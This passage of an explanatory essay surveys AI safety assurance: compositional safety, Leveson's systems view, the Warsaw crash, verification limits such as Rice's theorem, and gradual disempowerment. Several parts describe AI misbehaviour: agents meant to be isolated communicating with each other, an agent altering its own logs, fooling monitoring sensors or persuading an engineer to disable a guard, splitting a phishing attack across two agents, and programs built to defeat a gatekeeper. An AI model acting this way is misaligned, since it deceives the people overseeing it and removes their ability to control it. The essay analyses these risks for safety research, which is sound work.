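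Feedback causes a different problem when the property is stability, meaning that a system settles after a disturbance. Suppose two components in a loop each settle when left alone, and each passes on at most half of any disturbance it receives. A disturbance of 1 shrinks to at most 1/4 after one trip round the loop and 1/16 after two, and eventually dies away. If each component can double the disturbance, it may grow to 4 after one trip and 16 after two. This is why a microphone and loudspeaker that both work properly can howl when they are too close together.

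So a contract for stability must specify how much a component may amplify a disturbance. Capucci and Myers have a version of the rule for systems described by differential equations, but it preserves stability only if the components are stable by a large enough margin. They work through the case where one component feeds another. Checking this condition takes more work than comparing two flow rates, but an engineer can still do the calculation.

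### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) seems to contradict all this with a theorem that two AI agents can be safe separately but unsafe together. The theorem concerns capabilities, such as reading a database or sending an email, and rules for combining them. A rule S → T means that anyone with all the capabilities in S can obtain those in T. The closure of a set A, written cl(A), contains every capability that someone starting with A can reach by applying the rules repeatedly. A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

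The proof needs only three capabilities. Let a be reading patients' records, b posting on a public website, and f publishing patients' records, which is forbidden. (The letters are all the proof requires, and the medical setting is only an illustration.) The single rule is {a, b} → {f}. Then

cl({a}) = {a},

cl({b}) = {b}, and

cl({a, b}) = {a, b, f}.

An agent with only a is safe, and so is an agent with only b. If they work together, they can publish the records.

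The failure requires a rule that combines at least two capabilities. If every rule needed only one, two agents together could reach only what at least one of them could reach alone. Spera grants that the mathematics is not new, and that security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine individually harmless permissions.

Spera measured how common such joint rules are in 900 recorded runs from ToolBench and TaskBench, two public collections of tasks in which AI systems use software tools. In 42.6% of the runs, at least one step depended on several capabilities together (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench).

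The 42.6% figure supports the view that joint dependencies are common, so a method that cannot represent them will misdescribe many real tasks. It does not mean that 42.6% of the runs were dangerous. In Spera's example of an AI that books a trip to Paris, finding the best price requires the customer's profile, a flight search and a hotel search, and that combination harms nobody. The count also relied partly on an automatic rule for spotting dependencies, which Spera concedes may have found too many or too few.

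The title goes further than the theorem. The theorem refutes the practice of checking each agent separately and then assuming that the group is safe. It does not refute checking the group, and the same paper gives a fast way to do so:

1. Put all the agents' capabilities in one list.
2. Give each rule a counter that starts at the number of capabilities it needs.
3. Take each capability from the list and subtract one from the counter of every rule that needs it.
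4. When a counter reaches zero, add that rule's results to the list.
5. Stop when no unprocessed capability is left, and look for anything forbidden.

For the two hospital agents, the counter starts at 2. Reading records reduces it to 1, posting publicly reduces it to 0, and the forbidden capability appears. The number of steps grows only in proportion to the size of the rule list. With 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules that need at most four capabilities each, the check takes about 21,000 steps, which a computer finishes in a fraction of a second. Checking the agents two at a time could miss a rule that needs three capabilities held by three different agents.

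Writing a contract for each agent would expose the same danger. The contract for the agent that can post publicly would guarantee that it never publishes patients' records, assuming nobody gives it any. The contract for the agent that can read records would guarantee nothing about whom it passes them to, so nothing would support the first contract's assumption, just as with the tanks.

Obtaining the list of rules is harder. Somebody has to know, for example, that reading records and posting publicly together make it possible to publish those records. This is feasible for a few well-described tools, but language-model agents can write new programs and find uses for a tool that its makers never considered. If the list omits a rule, the check may pass a dangerous group, much as the guard on the first tank let in too much water because its model left out the rain. Spera treats learning the rules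 from logs of agents' behaviour as an open problem.

Some properties are harder to preserve when parts are combined. Security researchers have known since the 1980s that two programs can each keep a secret on their own but reveal it when connected. Suppose one program takes a secret bit, 0 or 1, flips it if a coin lands heads, and publishes the result. Another program publishes how the coin landed. Each output alone is random and reveals nothing about the secret, but anyone who reads both can work it out.

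"The tank never overflows" is a condition on each run of a system, so an observer can tell from one run whether it held. "The output reveals nothing about the secret" compares a run with the runs that would have happened if the secret had been different, so contracts about single runs do not cover it. Researchers have found stricter definitions of secrecy that still hold when components are combined, but an engineer has to choose one of them from the start.

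### Accidents in which every part worked

Safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who gave the earlier example of the gas tank with thicker walls, writes in a Communications of the ACM column that showing each component is safe in isolation does not prove that the whole will be safe. The assume-guarantee rule is consistent with this, since it also requires a proof about the connections between components. Her method is similar, too. She starts from the states that the whole system must never enter and works down to what each component must and must not do.

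Leveson describes accidents as failures of control. A controller compares the state of a process with a goal and sends a command, and sensors report the result. To choose a command, the controller needs a model of the process, and in her experience accidents most often occur when that model is wrong. For example, a pilot who does not realise the aircraft is stalling will not take the action needed to recover.

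The controller can be a program, a person or an organisation. Managers control engineers through budgets and procedures, and regulators control companies through rules and inspections. In her view, an accident investigation that stops at the pilot or the program covers only the bottom level of this structure.

She also claims that in hundreds of software-related accidents over 40 years, she has not seen one caused by faulty implementation of requirements that were correct, complete and safe. She says the requirements themselves were at fault, and that formal verification would not have prevented any of these accidents. One of her examples is guidance software that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket but led to the loss of an Ariane 5 when engineers reused it.

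This is strong evidence about accidents in industries where heavy testing already removes most coding errors before they can hurt anyone, but weaker evidence about attacks. The hackers DARPA hired to break into the quadcopter exploited faults in the code, but they could not break into the verified version. Leveson's experience suggests that proof will prevent few accidents of the kind she studies, but it does not suggest that proof is useless against attackers.

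### The crash at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm, ran off the end of the runway and went over an earth bank. Two of the 70 people on board died. According to *The A320 Accident in Warsaw*, the landing seemed smooth, if somewhat fast. But for 9 seconds after touchdown the pilots could not activate the wheel brakes, the reverse thrust or the spoilers, which are panels that reduce the wings' lift. The wheel brakes became effective only after 13 seconds. At 75 metres a second, a rough figure for a fast landing, an aircraft covers 675 metres of runway in 9 seconds.

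The software was preventing the pilots from braking because its criteria for a landing had not been met. Spoilers or reverse thrust can bring down an aircraft that is still flying, so the designers included a lock to prevent their use in flight. The software could not observe a landing directly, so it relied on weight on the landing gear and the spinning of the wheels as signs of one.

The crew had heard about gusts and a crosswind, so they came in fast and with one wing low, as pilots do in such conditions. Nobody had told them that the wind had since changed direction, or that the runway drained poorly. The aircraft touched down very lightly, the left landing gear did not compress enough, and the wheels slid on the water instead of spinning up.

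The software met its specification. Somebody could have proved that it never released the spoilers or reverse thrust without the required signs of a landing, but the aircraft would still have run off the runway.

Even a better program might not have helped if the sensors had stayed the same. The designers wanted the aircraft never to brake in the air and always to brake promptly on the ground. Suppose that a plane bouncing on one wheel and a plane sliding along a wet runway produce identical sensor readings. A program that relies only on those readings must give both planes the same command, so it will violate one requirement. To satisfy both, the designers would have to add a sensor or change the existing ones so that the readings differ.

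In contract terms, nobody had stated the assumption that an aircraft on the runway would soon have weight on both sides or spinning wheels. Whether that held depended on how the pilots landed, how recent the wind report was and how well the runway drained, and nobody responsible for those things had guaranteed it. If someone had listed the assumption, applying the assume-guarantee rule would have shown that this guarantee was missing. Leveson argues that people tend to discover such assumptions from accidents.

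Pilot error, the cause given in reference works, does not explain why an ordinary response to a crosswind left the pilots without brakes. Both had long experience on the A320, and one trained other pilots.

### When failures are not independent

Risk estimates also often depend on assumptions about whether parts fail independently. Suppose two alarms each fail once in 1,000 emergencies. If the failures are independent, both fail once in a million emergencies. If a single cause can disable both, they may fail together as often as once in 1,000. At Taum Sauk, one settling wall made both backup probes ineffective.

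Leveson complains that most such estimates assume independence and include only random hardware faults. She writes that nearly every accident she has examined involved a system with a risk assessment showing that the accident could not or would not happen.

Engineers can avoid the assumption by adding failure probabilities instead of multiplying them, as in the estimate for Manheim's layered car. The sum is an upper limit on the chance that anything fails, however the failures are related. *ScenicProver* (2025) is a framework for combining probabilistic results about systems with learned components. Adding leaves out the added safety from backups, which is usually the reason for having two alarms.

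The same problem arises when several AI systems check one another. Two monitors that each miss 1 in 100 harmful actions would both miss only 1 in 10,000 if their errors were independent. But two copies of the same model will probably miss many of the same actions, so the real figure could be close to 1 in 100. The agents being monitored may not be independent either. Roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another had in fact communicated, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), so an assumption of independence failed there rather than a proof.

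### Control structures around AI

Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies Leveson's account to AI. On this view, an AI system includes the people who use it and the institutions around it, and a controller needs four things to keep the system safe:

- a goal that includes the safety limits;
- a way to affect the process;
- a way to observe the process;
- an adequate model of the process.

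Dobbe uses these conditions to analyse a scandal in the Netherlands, where the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. Many families fell into heavy debt, and some lost their homes. Officials had used an automated system to classify families by risk. The system could affect people's lives, but it used illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards against wrongful accusations, and took no account of what an accusation would do to a family. Dobbe says that analysing the whole process would have revealed the need for a proper way to challenge the result. A proof that the software calculated its risk scores as specified would not have fixed any of these problems.

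A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how a danger can go unaddressed when a machine and a person share responsibility for safety. One of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed a pedestrian while the test driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was looking at her phone. US investigators named her inattention as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, not supervising its drivers effectively, and not protecting adequately against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention when an automated system seems to be working well.

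The car's safety depended on an attentive driver. Treating the driver's attention as guaranteed was unrealistic, because people find it hard to keep watching a machine when they almost never have to act. Dobbe advises changing the conditions in which people work, for example by giving them enough time to intervene and making mistakes visible while they are still reversible.

Assumptions can also become false after a system has entered service. Dobbe cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who found that organisations under pressure to cut costs tend to drift towards higher risk. For example, a proof may assume that an operator responds within ten seconds, which is true in January but false by June, when the operator has three more screens to watch. Dobbe therefore recommends ongoing audits, incident investigations and ways for staff to report problems without fear.

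This approach finds hazards that a proof about software cannot cover, but unlike the assume-guarantee rule, it has no theorem to show that the analyst has found them all. Dobbe's cases are also accidents and scandals studied afterward, when the missing safeguard is much easier to see. Dobbe admits that the flexibility of AI systems makes the analysis hard to apply, and suggests that this difficulty may help people decide when not to use AI.

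The essay *Engineering a Safer World*, named after Leveson's main book, points out that an AI agent, unlike a pump or an aircraft, can act on the people and organisations that are supposed to control it. If it alters its own logs, the company running it can no longer observe what it does. It might also deceive its users or influence the politicians who write the rules. The essay's author, who modelled such risks at the UK government's AI Security Institute, expects loss of control to happen more often through a series of such breaches, each making the next easier, than through a single event.

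This means the AI may be able to make some of a verified guard's assumptions about its surroundings false. A water tank's level sensor may break, whereas an AI may also try to fool the sensors that monitor it. Sha's requirement that faults in the AI must not corrupt the guard covers the guard's memory and software, but not the engineer who reads the guard's reports and can be talked into switching it off.

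### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that people usually cannot tell whether an AI model is safe without knowing how somebody will use it. They are mainly concerned with misuse, and their central example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a message that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. An email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to open a file may be an attack or an ordinary message from a colleague, depending on the file, which the model that wrote the email never receives.

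This problem is like the one with the sensor readings at Warsaw. An honest user and an attacker can send the model identical requests, so it has to help both or refuse both. If it refused to write any emails, it would be useless for ordinary work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, for example in email scanners, which can examine the attachment.

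They allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. The essay also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, until a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the subject consented. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the correction but added that refusing to make any nude images can still be a worthwhile tradeoff. They also say their argument applies less strongly to accidents and other failures that do not involve misuse.

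In May 2024, O'Keefe replied in *Jural Networks*, a newsletter on AI and law, that AI safety is *sometimes* a model property, because people can sometimes improve safety by intervening directly on the model. Other measures belong in the surrounding system, and he thinks choosing between the two approaches takes judgement about each case.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether examining the model alone can establish that its use will be safe, while O'Keefe asks whether changing the model can make its use safer. At Warsaw, different braking software might have prevented the crash, even though examining the software alone could not have shown that the landing would be safe.

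The value of building a refusal into a model depends largely on what share of the requests are malicious. If one in 1,000 requests for a persuasive email comes from a criminal, refusing them all turns away 999 honest people to stop one attacker, who can write the email by hand anyway. Refusal would be easier to justify if 900 of the 1,000 requests were malicious, since it would turn away only 100 honest people. The severity of the harm also matters, since a small chance of helping to cause an epidemic may justify many unnecessary refusals.

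AI agents have changed the phishing example since 2024. When one agent builds a fake login page and writes the email linking to it, a safeguard in the model has a much better chance of recognising the attack because the agent has access to both. The attacker can respond by asking one agent for the page and another for the email. Checking each agent separately may then reveal nothing wrong, as with the agents in Spera's theorem, so the defender has to examine the page and email together.

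## Do mathematical limits rule out complete assurance?

More care might have prevented the omissions at Taum Sauk and Warsaw. Some researchers make the stronger argument that complete assurance is mathematically impossible, however much care is taken. Most of their arguments build on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem is about yes-or-no questions about what programs do, such as "Does this program ever print a zero?" No procedure can answer such a question correctly for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has more than 1,000 lines, which anyone can check.

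The proof relies on the halting problem. In the 1930s Alan Turing showed that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop or run for ever. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of the answer, running for ever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs for ever". The procedure would be wrong about that program.

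Now suppose somebody claims to have a perfect test for whether a program ever wipes the disk. Take any program Q and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run Q in isolation, so that it cannot touch the disk.
2. When Q stops, wipe the disk.

The new program wipes the disk if Q stops and never wipes it if Q runs forever. We could therefore use the perfect test to determine, for every Q, whether it stops, which Turing proved impossible. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction, and it also works for other forbidden actions.

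In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied the reduction to AI that harms people. They argued that a superintelligent machine ought to be general enough to run any program, so ensuring its safety would mean solving the halting problem. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers care about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. They added that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

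The reply is correct about what Rice's theorem establishes. Any safety test that covers all programs must sometimes pass an unsafe program, reject a safe one, or fail to give an answer. A sound verifier avoids passing unsafe programs by rejecting some safe ones. The theorem does not rule out a proof about one particular program, such as the proof the seL4 team produced.

The suggestion about arbitrary programs is harder to follow today because many AI agents continually write and run new programs, and someone has to decide which of those programs may run.

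### What finite evidence can settle

Pérez-Acle (2026) studies that decision in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. An AI submits programs to a gatekeeper, which has one rulebook for programs it may allow and another for programs it must refuse. Every verdict needs a certificate, which is evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The theorem assumes that the programs can express any computation and have unlimited time and memory, and that the rule concerns only their visible behaviour.

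Under these assumptions, a rulebook can cover every unsafe program, but no rulebook can cover every safe program without also covering some unsafe ones. If a program wipes the disk at step 5,000, the number 5,000 is a certificate, because anybody can run the program that far and watch. But a million harmless steps don't show that a program never wipes the disk, because it may do so at the next step.

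Two other rules are harder still. One requires a program to answer every request eventually, and the other requires its published output to be the same whatever a secret is. Neither rulebook can be complete for these rules, because two outputs that agree so far may differ later, and an output that seems to have stopped may only be slow.

Pérez-Acle gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program checks these even numbers in turn and performs the forbidden action if it finds an exception. The program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. Nobody has found an exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but the conjecture remains unproven, so no gatekeeper can currently certify the program.

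The paper also shows how to construct a safe program that a given sound rulebook does not certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook, and wipes the disk if it finds one. If the rulebook certified the program, the program would wipe the disk, and the rulebook would not be sound. So the certificate doesn't exist, the search never ends, and the program is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checker. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers, and each was fewer than 1,000 characters longer than its checker.

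People often object to such theorems because real computers have limited time and memory. With a time limit, a gatekeeper can settle every case by running the program in isolation until the limit. But no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster in the worst case. A program could run the gatekeeper on itself and then do the opposite of what the verdict predicts, so any verdict on that program that arrived well before the limit would be wrong.

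Limited memory helps just as little, because a program with only 100 bits of memory can pass through 2¹⁰⁰ states before it has to repeat one. At a billion steps a second, that would take about 40 trillion years.

These are worst cases, and Pérez-Acle measured how often they arise by chance. Of 2.2 million random programs with 4 to 24 instructions, 1.6% were unsafe. A test that ran each program for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs among the longest, but a test of 128 steps missed none. Difficult programs are nearly always designed to be difficult. That is reassuring about honest mistakes, but much less so about an AI that might be trying to get past the gatekeeper.

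### Does complexity put safe behaviour out of reach?

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) looks for a limit in the amount of information a case contains. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list of results can print them.

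Hasan treats each use of an AI as one string x, which contains the input, the output and the policy that the output must obey. P(x) means that the output complies. The verifier is a fixed system of axioms and rules that proves only true statements, and a computer can list its proofs one by one. Hasan also assumes that compliant cases are plentiful, which ensures that some of them are very complex. The theorem is that, once n is large enough, the verifier cannot prove any statement of the form

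P(x) and K(x) > n.

Suppose a program that lists the verifier's proofs takes 10,000 bits, and n is a million. If the verifier could prove that the shortest description of some x is longer than n bits, the program could search for the first such proof and print its x. Storing n would take only a few dozen more bits. So x would have a description of little more than 10,000 bits, which contradicts the proof.

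The theorem does not support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a given complexity. It shows that the verifier cannot prove that x is both compliant and complex, but this is entirely because it cannot prove that x is complex. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that such a system cannot prove high complexity, with or without a policy. The verifier may still be able to prove that x is compliant.

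Suppose a policy forbids a car from exceeding 30 metres per second, and x contains the chosen speed and an hour of camera footage. The footage makes x very complex, but the verifier only has to read the speed and compare it with 30. It can therefore certify every compliant case, however complex, which contradicts the conclusion.

For a policy such as "this program never wipes the disk", the conclusion is true, but for the reason Pérez-Acle gives. Hasan recommends that each output carry its own proof of compliance. This is often good engineering, but it would not avoid the claimed limit, because the verifier, as defined, can already accept any valid proof.

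### Safe, trusted and general

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that an AI system cannot have all three of the properties in their title. Their definitions are:

- A system is safe if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

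In the simplest version of the proof, a system A checks whether programs always stop. A programmer writes a program G that runs A on G itself. If A outputs "always stops", G runs forever. Otherwise, G stops at once. If A is safe, it cannot output "always stops" for G, because that would be false. So G does stop, and anyone who trusts A can prove it in a few lines. Since A can never give this answer, which a person can prove, A is not an AGI.

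Retraining A to recognise G does not help, because the programmer can write a new G for the new version. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for systems that output probabilities and need only be accurate to within 25 percentage points.

People have the same weakness. If someone asks Maria, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?", she is wrong whether she says "yes" or "no". If she keeps quiet, everyone else knows that the correct answer is "no". Few would conclude that Maria lacks general intelligence. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that humans reason better than machines in general, and they point out that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

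Their definition of safety is also far from the ordinary one. Under it, a system that gives correct instructions for making a nerve agent is safe, but one that misjudges a single chess position is not. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a very capable AI must be dangerous. It does show that an AI verifier must sometimes decline to answer if it is never to be wrong, however intelligent it becomes.

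### Building only what somebody can verify

In response to arguments based on the halting problem, Omohundro says that engineers don't need a way to verify every possible program. They can design each system so that its safety can be proved. The online essay *Design, Implement and Verify* makes the same point about Rice's theorem. Programmers can write useful software despite the theorem because they develop each program together with their understanding of why it works.

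Guards avoid the problem in another way. Rice's theorem limits prediction, but the guard on the water tank only checks each request and makes no predictions about the AI.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to extend design for verification to the most capable AI. A neural network would learn, and other tools would then convert what it learned into ordinary code with a proof attached. They argue that the converted code need not perform any worse, because networks are powerful due to being easy to train, not due to being hard to understand.

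The conversion is the difficult part. One method is to have the AI write out what it knows as a program, much as a physicist writes down the law behind a falling ball. Tegmark and Omohundro admit that this may require an AGI, and by then it could be too late. The other method is to extract the algorithm from the network's internal workings, which nobody has done for a large language model.

In his 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark conjectured that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge people can extract. He also reported that AI could write verified code for 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and 27% in Lean. AI has become much better at this since then, but writing code to a given specification differs from finding out what a network has learned.

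Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is the only option. Computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. This is right in principle, because checking every state would itself be a proof. But for the program with 100 bits of memory, checking every state might take trillions of years. Failure to find a proof is therefore only weak evidence that a violation exists.

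### Machines that always stop

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building systems from a finite number of components that provably stop, combined so that the whole also stops. An ordinary neural network qualifies because it performs a fixed number of operations such as additions and multiplications. The paper also assumes a "judge", a program that checks whether an output is acceptable for a given input.

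If the inputs have a fixed length of L bits, one could in principle try all 2^L of them and run the judge on each output. Melo and colleagues concede that this is intractable. A 100-character message is 800 bits long, so there are about 7 × 10²⁴⁰ possible messages. They prefer to run the judge on each output as it is produced and replace any output it rejects with a harmless standard reply.

The guarantee can fail when a programmer puts the model in a loop, as in an AI agent. Each call to the model stops, but the agent may keep calling it forever, so a judge that waits for the agent's final result may never get one. Melo and colleagues therefore want a counter that forces the whole system into a permanent final state after a set number of steps. They compare an agent without a counter to the broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which keeps fetching water until the house floods.

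A limit of this kind is sensible, but it doesn't make checking practical by itself. The paper gives 2⁸⁰ steps as an example of a tractable limit, but running that many would take 38 million years at a billion steps a second. A system also doesn't have to stop to be verifiable, since the proof about the tank's guard has no time limit. Melo and colleagues say that a system that always stops is not necessarily aligned, only that a computer could then determine whether it is.

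### Systems that change themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) responds directly to Melo and colleagues. He accepts that one fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, but the check may be too slow to be practical, and it covers only that system. An AGI that rewrites itself might need a guarantee for every finite machine it could become. Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem rules out any general procedure for this, because no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true of every finite structure.

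Like Rice's theorem, this limit applies to methods that must work for all statements, and individual statements may still have easy proofs. For example, suppose the tank holds C litres instead of 100, and the guard's rule changes to match. If the tank starts with at least 6 litres to spare, the earlier argument still works, so one short proof covers tanks of every size.

Gumbau Mezquita's main new result is about systems that modify themselves, with a fixed rule turning each version into the next. Under certain conditions, no procedure can tell, for every version, whether the next step will preserve a given safety property. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, and that such a system is no longer general.

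One of the conditions is that the rule turns at least one safe version into an unsafe one. An engineer can choose a rule that never does this. For example, the system could propose any new version of itself, but a checker that it cannot alter would install the new version only if it came with a valid proof of the property. If the first version has the property, then by induction every later version has it too, even if the system never stops changing. Gumbau Mezquita would describe this as giving up some generality, and the system would indeed have to forgo any improvement that it could not prove safe, but it could still make others.

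The paper also argues that a second AI cannot solve the problem by supervising the first, because it would have to be equally general and would need its own supervisor. This objection is fair for a supervisor that must work out for itself what the first AI will do, but a proof checker's task is much easier. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a 300-line Python program that can check proofs far beyond the ability of anyone who reads its code.

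### What gets turned away

All these designs reject whatever they cannot prove safe, so their usefulness depends on how much they reject. Pérez-Acle measured this for some very simple machines. A crude gatekeeper that admitted only machines whose description contained no forbidden operation let in 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. For the rule about secrets, the share let in by a gatekeeper that admitted only machines that publish nothing fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. Better methods certified 98.2% of programs of up to four instructions as safe or unsafe, but they settled only 42.6% of the cases about secrets.

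These percentages probably overstate the loss for ordinary software, because programmers can rewrite a program that is rejected. For example, someone who wanted to search for exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture could delete the instruction to wipe the disk. Linux's eBPF verifier already admits an extension to the kernel only if it can prove the extension safe, and programmers whose safe code fails the check rewrite it until it passes.

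A trained neural network is much harder to rewrite, because the doubt can't be traced to any particular line of it. A general-purpose learning system does belong to a verifiable class in Melo and colleagues' sense, since a language model with a limit on the length of its replies always stops. That guarantees that an answer exists, but calculating it could still take too long.

Such a system is best placed behind a guard. Engineers can then prove, for example, that the guarded system never sends a payment above a fixed amount, but they cannot prove that its advice is good.

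### The property somebody has to supply

The theorems count against a universal test for safe programs, but they do not rule out proofs about particular systems. Even if all the theorems were false, complete assurance would be hardly any closer, because someone would still have to specify the right property to check. Each theorem starts with a property that is already defined. Melo and colleagues assume that the judge exists, and Pérez-Acle notes that the forbidden operation is "a specified event, not a model of harm".

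Young (2025) argues from information theory, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, that any specification of "harm" is necessarily incomplete. Young proposes physical limits on what an AI can do, which would hold whatever its software did. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with properties that are easy to state, especially in computer security, rather than wait for a definition of "Don't harm humans". Both proposals aim for bounded assurance.

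## Can society or nature be harmed when every system meets its specification?

Suppose a dam's controller is proven never to let the river flood, and it works as specified. The fish need a spring flood to breed, so within ten years they are gone. An engineer who learns about the fish can write a better specification, but ecologists and AI researchers have argued that some harms of this kind would be much harder to notice or undo. One philosopher thinks self-sustaining machines would eventually make the planet uninhabitable.

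### A forest without small fires

The ecological argument comes from Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management*. It concerns resilience, the capacity of an ecosystem to recover from a disturbance, and runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural variation, including floods, fires and droughts, helps to keep an ecosystem resilient.
2. Managers who hold one variable steady reduce that variation.
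3. Therefore, even managers who succeed at first leave the ecosystem more vulnerable to shocks from outside.

Fire suppression is a classic case. From 1935, the US Forest Service aimed to control every fire by 10 a.m. the day after it was reported, a target precise enough for a computer to check.

A simple model shows how meeting such a target could do harm. Dead wood builds up at 1 tonne per hectare a year, and lightning starts a fire every ten years. A fire that nobody puts out burns all the dead wood. The big trees survive a fire that burns 20 tonnes or less, but one that burns 30 tonnes kills them. Without firefighters, each fire burns 10 tonnes, so the big trees survive.

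Now suppose crews put out nine fires in ten, so that on average one fire a century escapes. The big trees survive an escaped fire only if at least one of the previous two fires also escaped and cleared the dead wood. The chance that the crews put out both is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so 81% of escaped fires kill the big trees. The crews have reduced burning by 90%, but a forest that used to survive every fire now loses its big trees about once in 120 years.

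Crews who put out 99 fires in 100 would let one escape only about once every thousand years. Better control therefore helps in this model, but only while it stays that good. If a fire escapes because of a drought or a budget cut, it will have decades of dead wood to burn. The argument is weaker for some mountain forests, which naturally burn only once in a century or more. Fierce fires are normal there, so a few decades of suppression change these forests much less.

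*The Pathology of Command and Control*, a later attempt to formalise the theory, calls it one of the most important in environmental governance, but finds that even its founding works state it inconsistently and informally. That makes the theory hard to test. It is safer to treat premise 1 as true of particular ecosystems and kinds of variation than as a law.

Holling and Meffe trace the failures to an assumption that the problem is well-bounded, clearly defined, fairly simple and roughly linear in cause and effect. Engineers need a problem that is close to well-bounded and clearly defined before they can prove anything, so the warning applies to them.

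The ecological lesson applies mainly to an AI whose task is to keep part of the world steady, such as a river, a power grid or a supply chain. If an AI deals with every ordinary disturbance on a grid, the human operators get no practice, and the first emergency they handle will be one the AI couldn't. The lesson has little bearing on a guard that stops an AI from sending more than £1,000, because the guard restricts the AI and leaves the world as variable as before.

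Holling and Meffe propose a "Golden Rule" that managers should retain the critical types and ranges of natural variation. An engineer could put some of this into a specification, for example by requiring the dam to release at least 200 cubic metres a second for three days each spring. A proof could cover that rule as easily as the rule against floods. But it is hard to know which variation is critical before the fish are gone. Holling and Meffe doubt that more regulation is the answer, and prefer incentives that lead to more flexible agencies and a better-informed public.

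### One acceptable replacement after another

A society can also lose something that nobody thought to specify. In Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, the loss is people's influence over their own institutions. Their argument has six steps, which reduce to these:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and judgement.
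2. AI will do more and more of this work, and organisations that hold back will lose out to those that don't.
3. As the systems come to need people less, people will have less influence over them.
4. Losing influence over one system makes it harder to keep influence over the others.
5. Therefore, people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI ever tries to seize power.

The second half of premise 1 is easy to overlook. Wages have made up about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of it. People earn money by making things for each other and spend it on what they want, so businesses have to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues argue similarly that a government funded by taxes on AI profits has much less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their work.

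Steps that are each acceptable might add up to harm. Suppose a government orders a benefits office with 100 clerks to stop paying supporters of the opposition. If all the clerks refuse, the order fails. Now suppose the office replaces the clerks with AI systems one at a time, and engineers verify that each AI calculates payments exactly as the current rules require. Clerks who refuse can still block 99% of the work after the first replacement, but only 5% after the ninety-fifth. No single replacement makes much difference, and every AI meets its specification. But together the replacements remove the government's need for many people's consent to carry out its orders, which nobody had listed as a safeguard.

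People might not feel any poorer while this happened. Suppose national income is 100 and wages are 60. AI then raises income to 500, while wages fall from 60% to 20% of it. Wages are now 100, so workers are two-thirds richer, but their share of income, and with it their influence over what the economy produces, is a third of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities.

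Earlier machines also replaced workers, and most people ended up better off. Kulveit and colleagues argue that those machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to move into more complex work, whereas AI may eventually compete with people at nearly every kind of thinking. This seems to favour narrow systems, but a large collection of them could have the same effect if together they did most jobs.

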